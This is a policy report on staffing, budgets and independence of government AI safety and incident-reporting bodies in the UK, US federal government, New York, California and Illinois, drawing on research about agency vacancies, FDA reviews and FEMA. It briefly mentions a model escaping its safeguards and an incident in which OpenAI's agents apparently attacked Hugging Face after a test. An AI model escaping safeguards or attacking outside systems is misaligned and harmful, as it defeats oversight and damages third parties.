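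Britain's AISI shows that a testing unit can have close ties to senior government and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on their newest models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by the American center. The center may have found some that the companies or the government kept secret, so the reports are better evidence of AISI's visibility than of its technical superiority.

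The main danger comes when the officials who receive the results can also stop the unit from publishing them. The US government could include testers in White House meetings and still let NIST decide the timing and content of public reports, with a fixed delay for anything that would help an attacker. By November 2026, the American center was no longer issuing public reports, and its budget was still $10 million. Congress decides budgets only once a year, so it's too early to say that the promised money won't come, but the center became less independent before receiving any of it.

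The planned move could also leave the center with fewer managers. The three people involved are less than a tenth of its staff of about 40, but if all three lead teams, half of the center's six teams would have to find a new leader or wait for one at the White House.

### What New York's parent department supplies

The DIGIT Office has benefited from having a parent department. WRFA reported that Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the RAISE Act when the office made its first full-time hire. If the department lent ten people for half their time over six months, they would provide about 3,750 productive hours, nearly half a year's work for the filing office in the earlier example. Those hours would come from the supervision of banks and insurers, so the department will eventually want its staff back.

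The office also has legal authority from its first day. According to Mondaq, it can write regulations that require more reporting, including after an incident, and it can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of some of the state's reporting duties. The department's experience drafting and defending regulations is useful here, even if its lawyers have never worked on AI.

Security would also be expensive for the DIGIT Office to set up alone. The RAISE Act requires a confidential way for developers to submit their risk summaries and limits access to authorised staff. A financial regulator already has systems for controlling who reads companies' secrets. The DIGIT Office may need stronger protection for some files, since a description of how a model escaped its safeguards could be more dangerous if it leaked than a bank's accounts.

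A new office that had to set up its own payroll, buildings and purchasing before hiring anyone would probably have missed the November opening of developer registration.

The disadvantage is that another unit may depend on the parent's decisions. The attorney general enforces the law, but the DIGIT Office receives the incident reports and can choose whether to share them with her. If the office is slow to pass on a suspicious report, the ASSET Unit could start investigating late even if it has enough investigators. An agreement to send the attorney general every incident report within a day would remove this problem at little cost.

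### A protected unit or a separate agency

AISI can use its parent's payroll and legal staff without following all the usual rules on hiring and pay. It also has support from the prime minister's office. This arrangement is quick to set up, which matters when models change every few months.

Ministers gave the institute these freedoms and could take them away, because no act of Parliament protects it. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" without a new law. AISI has kept its funding and its right to publish mainly because successive governments wanted it to. The American center was in a similar position until the US administration changed.

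A separate agency would have its own budget request, personnel office and legal powers, and its head could speak to the legislature without going through a larger department. It would also need its own staff for work the parent now does. Suppose it needed eight employees for payroll, recruitment, finance, purchasing, legal advice, computer security and buildings. At $250,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year.

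| Annual budget | Share spent on eight support staff |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $20 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 2% |

Independence is expensive for the center at its present size but would be cheap at the size some members of Congress want. Separation would also take time, because lawmakers would have to define the agency's duties and the agency would then have to set up its own systems. The staff would probably do less testing during those months.

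A separate agency is also subject to political control, since the president may choose its head and Congress can cut its budget. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would probably do more for a center's independence than making it a separate agency, and Congress could require both for a center that stayed inside NIST.

### Funding by fees

The RAISE Act requires large AI developers to pay assessments, which are fees that cover the cost of supervising them. New York has not published the amounts. If ten developers split the DIGIT Office's $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.04 million a year. That is about 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest companies. Charging in proportion to revenue would lower the fees for smaller developers, but the office would then depend on one or two companies for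 most of its money.

Fee income can grow with the office's workload. If the number of developers doubles, the office can collect twice as much without asking the legislature to take money from schools or hospitals. Fees can also protect the office from general budget cuts if the law reserves the money for its work.

Collecting fees from companies doesn't give the office permission to spend them. The legislature could still limit the office's budget, the department could refuse to create posts, and a state hiring freeze could apply to jobs that the fees pay for. A law that introduces fees needs to specify who may use them to create posts.

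The fee formula also affects how stable the regulator's income is. The EU's Digital Services Act limits each platform's annual fee to 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Net income would be a poor basis for charging AI developers, which can have large revenues and still lose money. Fees based on revenue or computing power would be steadier, and a regulator could check either figure against documents it already receives.

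Staff may come to see the companies that pay fees as customers, a problem drug regulators have long faced. An AI office can reduce this risk by setting fees by formula and having them paid into a public account, so that no developer can bargain over its bill or withhold payment during an investigation.

Fees suit New York better than they suit CAISI, because New York's developers have to comply with the law, while the federal center depends on voluntary agreements. If the center charged for its tests, a company could decline to take part, and the fee would give the companies with the most to hide a good excuse. To fund the center through fees, Congress would have to make testing compulsory or charge every large developer, whether or not it gave the center access.

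### The bills in Congress

Congress has still not formally authorised the center, but several bills would do so. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, has advanced the furthest. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors, and it cleared the House Science Committee a week later. It would establish the center in law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032.

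Hardly anyone involved thinks $20 million is enough. Obernolte called the figure insufficient, and Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported an increase. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have backed Obernolte's amendment for $100 million. According to Roll Call, Obernolte offered the amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the correct amount. Transformer's sources said a procedural rule stopped the increase, because a bill may not authorise more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. Both accounts may be true if the rule made a vote on the amendment pointless.

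The $100 million figure first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise that amount for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029. If the center spent half on staff, it could employ between 128 people at $390,000 each and 200 at $250,000. To reach that size, it would have to recruit much faster than in the earlier growth example, where a body with 20 hires a year and 25% turnover stops growing at 80 people. At 80 people, most of the new staff money would go unspent.

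The draft would also add to the workload. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would certify private organisations to audit AI companies. Someone would have to inspect the auditors and handle complaints about them, so part of the tenfold increase would pay for new duties rather than more testing.

In its amended text of H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee (2026) placed the center inside NIST and wrote that the Commerce Secretary "may" study a transfer, so the Secretary could decline to do so. The June draft would have gone further by moving the center out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed other departments, but Transformer judged in July that no move was likely soon.

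Two other bills would leave the center where it is but assign important work elsewhere. The American AI Security Act would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, under rules written by the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days for each review, extendable by another 30, and that the company could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Staffing would therefore be critical, because a short-handed review team would let models through unexamined.

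The AI Kill Switch Act would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security and let the department order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing, so it might not cover a case like the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test at OpenAI.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would write the center into law and widen federal authority to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Of these bills, only this one directly addresses how quickly the center could fill new posts.

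| Proposal | Effect on the center | Money per year | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Writes it into law inside NIST; permits a study of a transfer | $20 million, 2027–2032 | Cleared House committee in June 2026; no floor vote by 17 September |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Writes it into law, moves it out of NIST and has it license auditors | $100 million, 2027–2029 | Sponsors split it into 11 bills; Republicans hoped in November to pass it by 3 January 2027 |
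| Future of AI Innovation Act | Writes it into law; widens hiring authority | Not reported | Introduced in the Senate on 26 February 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Gives compulsory model reviews to the NSA | Not reported | Introduced on 10 November 2026; with two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Gives incident reports and shutdown orders to Homeland Security | Not reported | Introduced on 23 July 2026; with one House committee |

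None of the Science Committee's bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte at that point hoped to combine the parts of the Great American AI Act for a vote in December. On 24 November the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans still wanted to pass the summer bill, with its $100 million a year, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

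The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the draft's safety provisions, now a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without Obernolte. The two lawmakers disagree mainly over how far federal law should override the states. That dispute has little to do with the center's budget, but it could still delay the money if party leaders insist on passing everything together.

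As of 4 December, Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas would go into a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Even a successful bill would only authorise the $20 million or $100 million, so the center's managers can't safely offer permanent jobs based on either figure.

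## What studies find about vacancies and agency performance

A team of five that loses one person loses a fifth of its capacity, but its cases may then take three and a half times as long. Studies of real agencies also link vacancies to slower reviews and lower performance ratings. Their results conflict on staff turnover, and most of the organisations they cover are far larger than an AI safety unit.

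### Why one empty post can slow a small team so much

Suppose five people assess incident reports and each can close ten a month. The team can close 50 reports a month and receives 36. It has enough staff on average, but reports arrive at irregular times and some take much longer than others, so a queue forms in busy weeks. For a single queue with random arrivals, the average time from a report's arrival to its closure is:

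**average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)**

With all five people at work, the time is 1 ÷ (50 − 36), or 0.07 months (about two days). With one post empty, it is 1 ÷ (40 − 36), or 0.25 months (more than a week).

| People at work | Capacity per month | Average time per case | Open cases on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 0.04 months | 1.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.07 months | 2.6 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.25 months | 9 |
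| 3 | 30 | Keeps rising | Rises by 6 a month |

The delay depends on spare capacity, which falls from 14 cases a month to four when one of the five staff leaves. Adding a sixth person would save less than a day per case. Studies could therefore find almost no benefit from hiring in a well-staffed office and a large benefit in an overloaded one.

Losing one person affects a large team far less than a small one, though losing a fifth of its staff would hurt it just as much. If a team of 50 with ten times the workload of a team of five lost one person, its average time per case would rise by only 8%. The larger team is also unlikely to lose a fifth of its staff at once. At the 9.1% vacancy rate that results from 20% turnover and six months to fill a post, a team of five has at least one empty post 38% of the time, while a team of 50 has ten or more about 1% of the time. About 7% of the time,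 the small team is down to three people or fewer and its backlog keeps growing. These percentages assume that people leave independently of each other.

The queue formula makes several other assumptions:

- **The whole team works on one case at a time.** If each person handles cases alone, the average time rises from 0.13 months to 0.30, or 2.3 times as long. The wait before anyone opens a report rises much more, from less than a day to about six days.
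- **Reports arrive independently, at a steady average rate.** Incidents that come in clusters make the queue longer at every staffing level.
- **Most cases are short and a few are very long.** If all cases took about the same time, the queue would be shorter.
- **The post stays empty long enough for the queue to settle.** With four people at work this takes many months, so a three-month gap does less damage than the table implies.
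- **Staff don't cut corners.** If they read each report faster as the pile grows, the delay stays short but they miss more.

The formula also applies only to work that arrives from outside. A testing body that chooses which models to examine would respond to a vacancy by examining fewer.

### Empty leadership posts

The Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024) reports that 30% or more of leadership jobs at US Cabinet departments have no Senate-confirmed appointee at any given time. When a leadership post in a federal agency has no confirmed official, an acting official usually does the job, in principle for no more than 210 days, though the limit is longer after a change of president or while a nominee waits for a Senate vote. Research on these vacancies therefore mostly compares temporary heads with permanent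 ones.

In *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, Piper and Lewis (2022) counted how many months each agency went without a confirmed head between President Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and June 2020. The average was 17 months. They compared these counts with a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated, from 1 to 5, how well their agency carried out its mission. The analysis covers up to 77 agencies, each with at least five respondents.

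Executives may rate their own agencies too highly. Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, therefore used a different part of the same survey, in which executives rated the three agencies they worked with most and two others. They estimated the performance of 142 agencies from 4,555 ratings and had enough data to compare vacancies in 125 of them.

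The two sets of ratings use different scales, so the table shows the estimates in standard deviations, a measure of how widely agencies' ratings spread around the average.

| Months without a confirmed head | Fall when executives rate their own agency | Fall when executives rate other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.4 |
| About 42, the whole period | 0.5–0.9 | 0.6 |

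If ratings follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.6 would move an average agency from 50th place out of 100 to about 74th. One year without a confirmed head would move it to about 58th.

Poor performance might instead have caused the vacancies, since a badly run agency may struggle to attract a good nominee. A president may also neglect both an agency's performance and its leadership. The first problem, called reverse causation, affects most research on vacancies because weak organisations also lose staff.

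Piper and Lewis tested whether agencies with less skilled workforces later had longer vacancies, using ratings of each agency's workforce from a 2014 survey, before any of the vacancies they counted. The estimate pointed in that direction, but the difference was not clear. Vacancies and performance were also still linked when they looked only at agencies with highly skilled staff, or only at agencies whose work was a priority for the president. Richardson and colleagues also accounted for earlier workforce ratings, along with presidential priorities and agencies' political leanings.

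These checks make reverse causation less likely but don't rule it out. Before Piper and Lewis adjusted for other differences between agencies, their result was not statistically significant. They calculate that an unmeasured factor explaining just over 5% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and performance would be enough to make the adjusted result insignificant too. Only 9% of the executives they approached completed the survey. The later paper uses the same survey and covers the same three and a half years of one presidency, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. It does make self-flattery an unlikely explanation. Party bias is also a weak explanation, because Republican and Democratic executives largely agreed on which agencies performed well.

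#### Why a temporary head might matter

Richardson and colleagues give the example of Kathleen McGettigan, a career official who became acting head of the Office of Personnel Management in January 2021. The office had a long-standing backlog of federal retirement claims, which staff processed by hand in a former limestone mine. Automating the work would have taken years and required the cooperation of hundreds of agencies. McGettigan and everyone whose help she needed knew that she would probably be in charge for only a few months. The Senate confirmed a permanent director in June.

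The survey answers fit this account. According to Piper and Lewis, executives in agencies with long vacancies were less satisfied with their agency and less likely to say it was investing in its future. These executives also reported that political appointees and congressional committees made less effort to get the agency what it needed. They did not report a clearly weaker sense of urgency. This suggests that staff under an acting head continue their current work but put off large projects.

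Leadership vacancies may do most of their damage early. When Richardson and colleagues allowed the effect to change over time, their estimates implied that the first year without a confirmed head lowered an agency's rating by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points, or nearly half a standard deviation, while the third year lowered it very little. The researchers suggest that after a long enough vacancy, staff and outsiders start to treat the acting head as permanent, and the acting head starts to plan further ahead.

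#### Capable acting heads

Acting officials can be better managers than the people they stand in for. Many have spent their careers in the agency. Earlier research cited by Piper and Lewis found that programmes run by career officials performed better than comparable ones run by political appointees. O'Connell, a legal scholar who studies temporary leaders, concludes that acting officials generally hurt performance and accountability but sometimes bring needed expertise.

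Piper and Lewis found that their main result stayed about the same when they accounted for whether the acting head was a career official or a political appointee. That suggests the harm comes more from the job being temporary than from the quality of the person doing it. If so, a parent department could reduce the harm without finding a better candidate, by telling an acting head to expect to stay for a year and letting them start projects that will outlast them.

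### Too few people to do the work

An agency can have a permanent head and still have too few staff. In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) analysed more than 22,000 reviews by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which checks other agencies' draft regulations before they take effect. When OIRA was short of staff and had more work, reviews took longer and presidents found it harder to get their priority regulations through quickly.

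The finding about priorities is the more surprising, since one might expect a president to get urgent work moved to the front of the queue. But moving it forward saves time only if somebody is free to do it or can drop something else, and analysts who already have several urgent files can't do much with another.

OIRA's size makes it an unusually useful comparison. It started in 1981 with 75 full-time equivalents and has generally shrunk since, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget*. Roll Call's commentary *More Resources for Regulatory Review Would Benefit Consumers* (2013) describes a fall from 90 staff to 45. The starting figures conflict, perhaps because they measure different things, but both are within the range of today's AI safety bodies.

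Because all the reviews took place in one office, differences between strong and weak agencies can't explain the result. Political conditions that changed at the same time as staffing are a greater concern. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (2013) reports that the average review took 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first part of 2013. Federal employees interviewed for an official report named reduced staffing as one of several causes, but their main explanation was that officials did not want to issue costly or controversial rules during an election year. Comparing only the office's staff numbers with its delays would therefore have overstated the effect of staffing. Bolton and colleagues included political factors in their analysis and found that both staffing and political factors mattered.

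A long review can be a good one. The Roll Call commentary cites its authors' own research, which found that longer reviews went together with better analysis of a regulation's effects, and uses this to argue for a larger staff. The finding also means a review office could look more efficient simply by checking less.

#### Drug reviewers and approval times

The best-known estimate of how extra reviewers affect review times comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 new drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. For every 100 additional staff, the agency reviewed an application 3.3 months faster. If staffing had stayed at its 1980 level, approvals would have continued to take around 24 months, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003).

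A hundred people was a modest increase for the FDA. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* reports that the agency's drug-review centre had 1,408 full-time equivalents in 1992 and 1,780 in 2000. About 7% more staff therefore cut approval times by 3.3 months, or 14% of the 24 months. The comparison is rough because the staffing and approval figures come from different years, but it is consistent with the queue example, where time per case changes by a larger percentage than capacity.

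Reverse causation is less of a problem here than in the leadership studies. If Congress gave the FDA more reviewers because its approvals were slow, approvals should be slower in years with more staff, but Carpenter and colleagues found the opposite. Other changes over the 24 years, such as better computers or better-prepared applications, are harder to rule out.

The 1992 law that introduced company fees is another possible cause. Carpenter told Outsourcing-Pharma that the effect of staffing was already visible several years before the law, and that his team had looked for other effects of the law and found little. A few weeks later, Olson published an article in the same journal subtitled *PDUFA Matters*, after the law's initials. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the FDA spent most of the fee money on hiring reviewers.

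The same law gave the FDA deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes later work by Carpenter, which found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were up to seven times more likely to receive a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The researchers checked whether these drugs had been riskier from the start, but the drugs were no more likely than others to be the first of their type, to have gone to an advisory panel or to treat conditions with urgent demand. The likelier explanation is that reviewers who were short of time missed problems.

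An AI office that had to answer every incident report within ten days could have the same difficulty. Its average response time would look good even in a year when it was understaffed, and its mistakes would come to light later, if at all.

#### When staff numbers don't explain the difference

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours faster approvals, found in *An FDA Report Card* that the FDA's cancer and antiviral divisions approved new medicines about twice as fast as the average for the drug-review centre and three times as fast as the slowest division. According to the institute, these divisions had no more resources than the others, their work was no simpler and their decisions were no less safe.

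If that is right, a slow division could gain more from copying a fast one than from a moderate increase in staff. But cancer and HIV drugs often treat patients who will die without them, so reviewers and companies have a strong reason to hurry, and both may accept risks they would refuse in a drug for high blood pressure. Other divisions may therefore be unable to copy some of the speed.

The finding is compatible with the estimate of Carpenter and colleagues. They measured what happened as the agency's total staff changed, while the institute compared divisions at a given level of resources. Both staffing and working methods can affect speed. A manager with a backlog should still find out why cases are slow before asking for more posts. If every report waits three weeks for one lawyer's signature, hiring five more engineers will only add to the reports waiting for it.

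### People who leave and are replaced

High turnover can hurt an agency even if it has no empty posts. The effect is difficult to measure because people tend to leave agencies that are already performing poorly.

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) studies Brazil, where a new mayor's party often replaces local government staff. It compares municipalities where the party in office narrowly lost an election with ones where it narrowly won. Such close results are partly luck, so the two groups should have had similar schools beforehand. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, protects against reverse causation much better than a survey of executives does.

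Municipalities replaced more managers and ordinary staff after a change of party. In an earlier draft of the paper, Akhtari and colleagues describe a sharp rise in the replacement of headteachers and teachers in the schools the municipality controlled. Test scores in these schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 47th or 48th. Scores did not fall in local schools outside the municipality's control, so it is unlikely that the election simply disrupted the whole town.

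The effect is small, and turnover may not be the only cause. A new party may also change school budgets, supplies or priorities. The people it dismisses may also be quite different from those who would have resigned.

Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian result, then applied the same method to Chile and found no effect on test scores. Taking both countries together, he calls the effect weakly negative. The Chilean result is weaker evidence that turnover is harmless if elections there led to fewer teachers being replaced than in Brazil, because there would have been less turnover to affect scores.

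Services can also get worse before the new staff arrive. Toral's *Turnover* uses close elections to study Brazilian mayors who had lost but not yet left office. Their governments dismissed temporary employees and hired more permanent civil servants, and local healthcare declined before the winners took over. An AI body with many fixed-term staff could be similarly vulnerable, because temporary contracts are usually the easiest to end when a department has to cut jobs quickly.

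Turnover among leaders, as distinct from vacancies, did not clearly hurt US agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had four confirmed or acting secretaries during Trump's first term, but lacked a confirmed one for only about four months. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had the same acting head throughout and never had a confirmed one. Piper and Lewis found no effect from the number of leaders after accounting for the length of vacancies. Richardson and colleagues even found slightly better ratings in agencies that had changed leaders more often, perhaps because some of those changes removed poor managers. The two papers did not count engineers or analysts, so their results don't show the effect of losing them.

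All of these studies use data from before the US federal job cuts of 2025 and 2026. Losing many staff at once could do more harm than losing the same number over several years, because few experienced people might remain to train the replacements.

### What carries over to a unit of 20 to 150 specialists

OIRA is the closest match to an AI safety body. Its few dozen analysts review complicated documents from outside, and it sits within a much larger organisation whose leaders care about the results. A short-staffed AI unit would probably also be slow, and a minister probably could not always speed it up by declaring a case urgent. The manager would need the unit's own records to estimate the delay.

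The FDA estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 additional reviewers shouldn't be scaled down to predict that ten new people would save an AI unit about ten days. Ten people are less than 1% of the FDA's drug-review centre but a quarter of a 40-person AI unit. They might clear the unit's entire backlog, or do little if it had none.

The leadership studies help explain why vacancies matter, but their numbers are less useful here because they cover posts that require Senate confirmation, which the CAISSI director's does not. Another difference is that CAISSI's acting director heads NIST, so he will probably still oversee the center after a permanent director arrives. That may make his promises more credible than those of a typical acting director.

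Hesitation by outsiders could harm a testing body more than an ordinary agency. AISI and CAISI both depend on voluntary testing agreements, which companies can put off until they know who will be in charge. Companies have to deal with a drug regulator even when its head is temporary.

The evidence on turnover gives the least guidance. The best estimates are of its effects on Brazilian schoolchildren, and the same method showed no effect in Chile. An engineer who takes knowledge of a private test system to another employer might be harder to replace than a teacher, but none of these studies measured that difference.

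A small unit can limit the delays caused by a departure by employing slightly more people than its average workload requires. In the queue example, a sixth person saves less than a day per case while everyone is at work. But after one person leaves, a team that started with six still closes cases in about two days, while a team that started with five needs more than a week. The sixth person mostly provides cover for vacancies, which matters more to a unit that takes six months to fill a post than to one that takes six weeks.

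Extra generalists won't help if the missing person has a rare skill. Suppose a unit with 40 posts has two biologists who can each close ten biology cases a month, and 14 new ones arrive each month. With both at work, a case takes about five days on average. If one leaves, the backlog grows by four cases a month until a replacement starts. After six months, 24 extra cases are waiting, although the unit's official vacancy rate is only 2.5%.

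## Staff shortages in disaster and incident-response agencies

California's governor asked for two posts to handle AI incident reports in an emergency agency with 1,914 posts. Two people can probably log the reports but not check many of them. Emergency agencies usually handle a sudden rise in work by borrowing surge staff from other agencies or states. This will be harder after an AI incident, because few people can assess one and several governments may want them in the same week.

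California and Illinois send AI incident reports to their emergency agencies, while New York sends them to an office in its financial regulator. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would send federal reports to the Department of Homeland Security. Two of that department's agencies, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have lost staff since January 2025.

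### California's two posts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report little about an incident. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review every developer report and may review reports from the public. The section on incident reports gives Cal OES no power to demand more details, although a developer may amend its report.

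Under the law, Cal OES also receives large developers' confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, final version) and must limit access to staff who need to see them. From 1 January 2027, it must also write an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. If the federal government introduces reporting rules that are at least as strict, Cal OES can let developers follow those instead.

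The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March includes the governor's request for this work. The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, asked for four times as many posts to implement the same law.

| Request for fiscal 2026–27 | Posts | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES: AI incident reports and risk summaries (SB 53) | 2 | $618,000 |
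| Cal OES: guide to AI and cybersecurity (AB 979) | 2 | $717,000 |
| Cal OES: plans for evacuating pets (AB 478) | 3 | $668,000 |
| Department of Justice: SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million |

The request for the AI reports is $309,000 per post, compared with $223,000 for the pet evacuation posts. The difference may come from higher salaries or from the cost of the reporting system.

Both houses supported the requests in their budget plans. A later *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for 28 May, and the California Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* proposed approving the SB 53 posts at Cal OES and the Department of Justice without changes. These plans came before the final budget, which may differ.

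The legislature passed SB 53 without an estimate of what it would cost Cal OES. The July 2025 version of the bill sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee used that version in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 20 August. By September the bill sent the reports to Cal OES instead, according to a later Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis. The governor's administration told the Senate budget committee that the earlier estimates left out the agency's costs because of late amendments.

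The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but the funding request was for the fiscal year starting on 1 July, so existing staff had to handle any reports in the first six months. If Cal OES started recruiting on 1 July and took 225 days, as in the example hire, the new employees would start on 11 February 2027, after the annual reporting duty begins.

Whether two people are enough depends on how closely they read. In the earlier example of an office that supervises ten developers, 24 incident reports and 40 risk summaries took 5,600 hours a year, the work of 3.7 people. California's two employees would have about 3,000 productive hours a year. If they did nothing else, they could spend about 47 hours on each of those 64 documents, enough to read it carefully and ask the developer some questions. But five serious incidents in one month, at 100 hours each, would take them two months.

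Unlike a new office, Cal OES already staffs a State Warning Center day and night (California Senate Governmental Organization Committee, 2023), so somebody can always take an urgent call. The duty officer would still need an AI specialist to phone, and with only two specialists, each would be on call every other week. The two people who write the AI cybersecurity guide might be able to share the on-call work, but the request includes less money for them in the second year and none after that.

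Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* hosts the portal for AI reports on its website. If the two new employees work in that center, a wildfire is unlikely to take them away from AI reports, but a large cyberattack might. An AI incident can also be a cyberattack, like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The center would then have to help the victims and assess the developer's report at the same time.

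Emergency staff may also have little time to learn unfamiliar technical work. Cal OES paused its replacement of the state's 911 telephone network in late 2024 after dispatch centers reported lost and misrouted calls. It later listed the burden of testing on dispatch staff as one of three main problems. Handling AI reports would be a much smaller task, but it would also compete with emergencies for staff time.

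California has expanded its emergency agency, Cal OES, before, mostly for purposes other than AI incidents. In 2022 the governor sought 163 posts and $239 million for the agency, mainly to strengthen general emergency response, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Governor's Office of Emergency Services Proposals* (2022). The analysts wanted a strategic plan to guide such decisions. A plan for AI incidents could estimate how many reports will arrive and how many specialists the state needs in a busy month.

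### Illinois's two recipients

Illinois's law, Senate Bill 315, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS), according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's deadline is 15 days. A statement from the bill's sponsor, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, names the same two recipients and gives a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents.

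Besides incident reports, the emergency agency receives developers' regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the agency must set up a reporting channel for developers and the public, and that both offices receive redacted copies of the independent audits the law requires.

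The two offices can sensibly divide the work, with the attorney general's lawyers looking for violations and the emergency agency looking for danger to the public, but both need technical advice. If each employed two AI specialists, the state would need four people for one set of reports, whereas a shared team of two could advise both. Each office might also assume that the other has checked the developer's account.

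Illinois doesn't appear to have published a request for posts or money for this work at the emergency agency. Fees may eventually cover some of the cost. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says large developers will have to pay these fees. Illinois, like New York, would still have to create the posts.

### How FEMA staffs a disaster

FEMA can't employ enough permanent staff for its worst month without having many of them idle in a quiet one. It therefore combines several kinds of employment:

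| Group | Terms of employment | Use in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent employees | Ordinary federal jobs | Run the agency and lead many responses |
| Term employees, called CORE | Full-time, usually for two to four years, renewable | Respond to disasters and manage the long recovery |
| Reservists | On call, paid when they work | Join when FEMA deploys them |
| Local hires | Short appointments near the disaster | Help with recovery where they live |
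| Surge Capacity Force | Volunteers from other federal agencies | Join when FEMA's own staff are not enough |

This system lets the agency expand within days, but it depends on people being available. A reservist may have another job, and an employee of another agency can come only if a manager there agrees. Term employees are more reliably available, although the government can reduce their number just by not renewing their appointments.

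The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2023 that FEMA's disaster workforce had been 35% below its target at the start of fiscal 2022, in October 2021. The agency had about 11,400 disaster employees and wanted 17,670. FEMA officials told the auditors that the pandemic and a rising number of disasters had led to burnout and departures.

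FEMA's 35% gap compares its staff with its estimate of the people it needed, not with its authorised posts, so it isn't a vacancy rate. An AI unit with every authorised post filled could have a gap just as large if its department had authorised too few. California could fill both its posts and still be 1.7 people short of the 3.7 in the workload example.

FEMA lost more people in 2025. The GAO reported that September that the agency had about 23,350 employees on 1 June, almost 2,500 (9.5%) fewer than at the start of the year. This total covers the whole agency, so it doesn't mean that the disaster workforce had doubled since 2021. In early 2026 FEMA also let some term appointments expire.

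### When disasters overlap

Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck the United States and its Caribbean territories within about four weeks in 2017, and large wildfires followed in California. FEMA sent staff to the early disasters before it knew how many it would need for the later ones. The GAO found that in October, when deployments peaked, 54% of deployed staff were working in roles they weren't qualified for under FEMA's standards.

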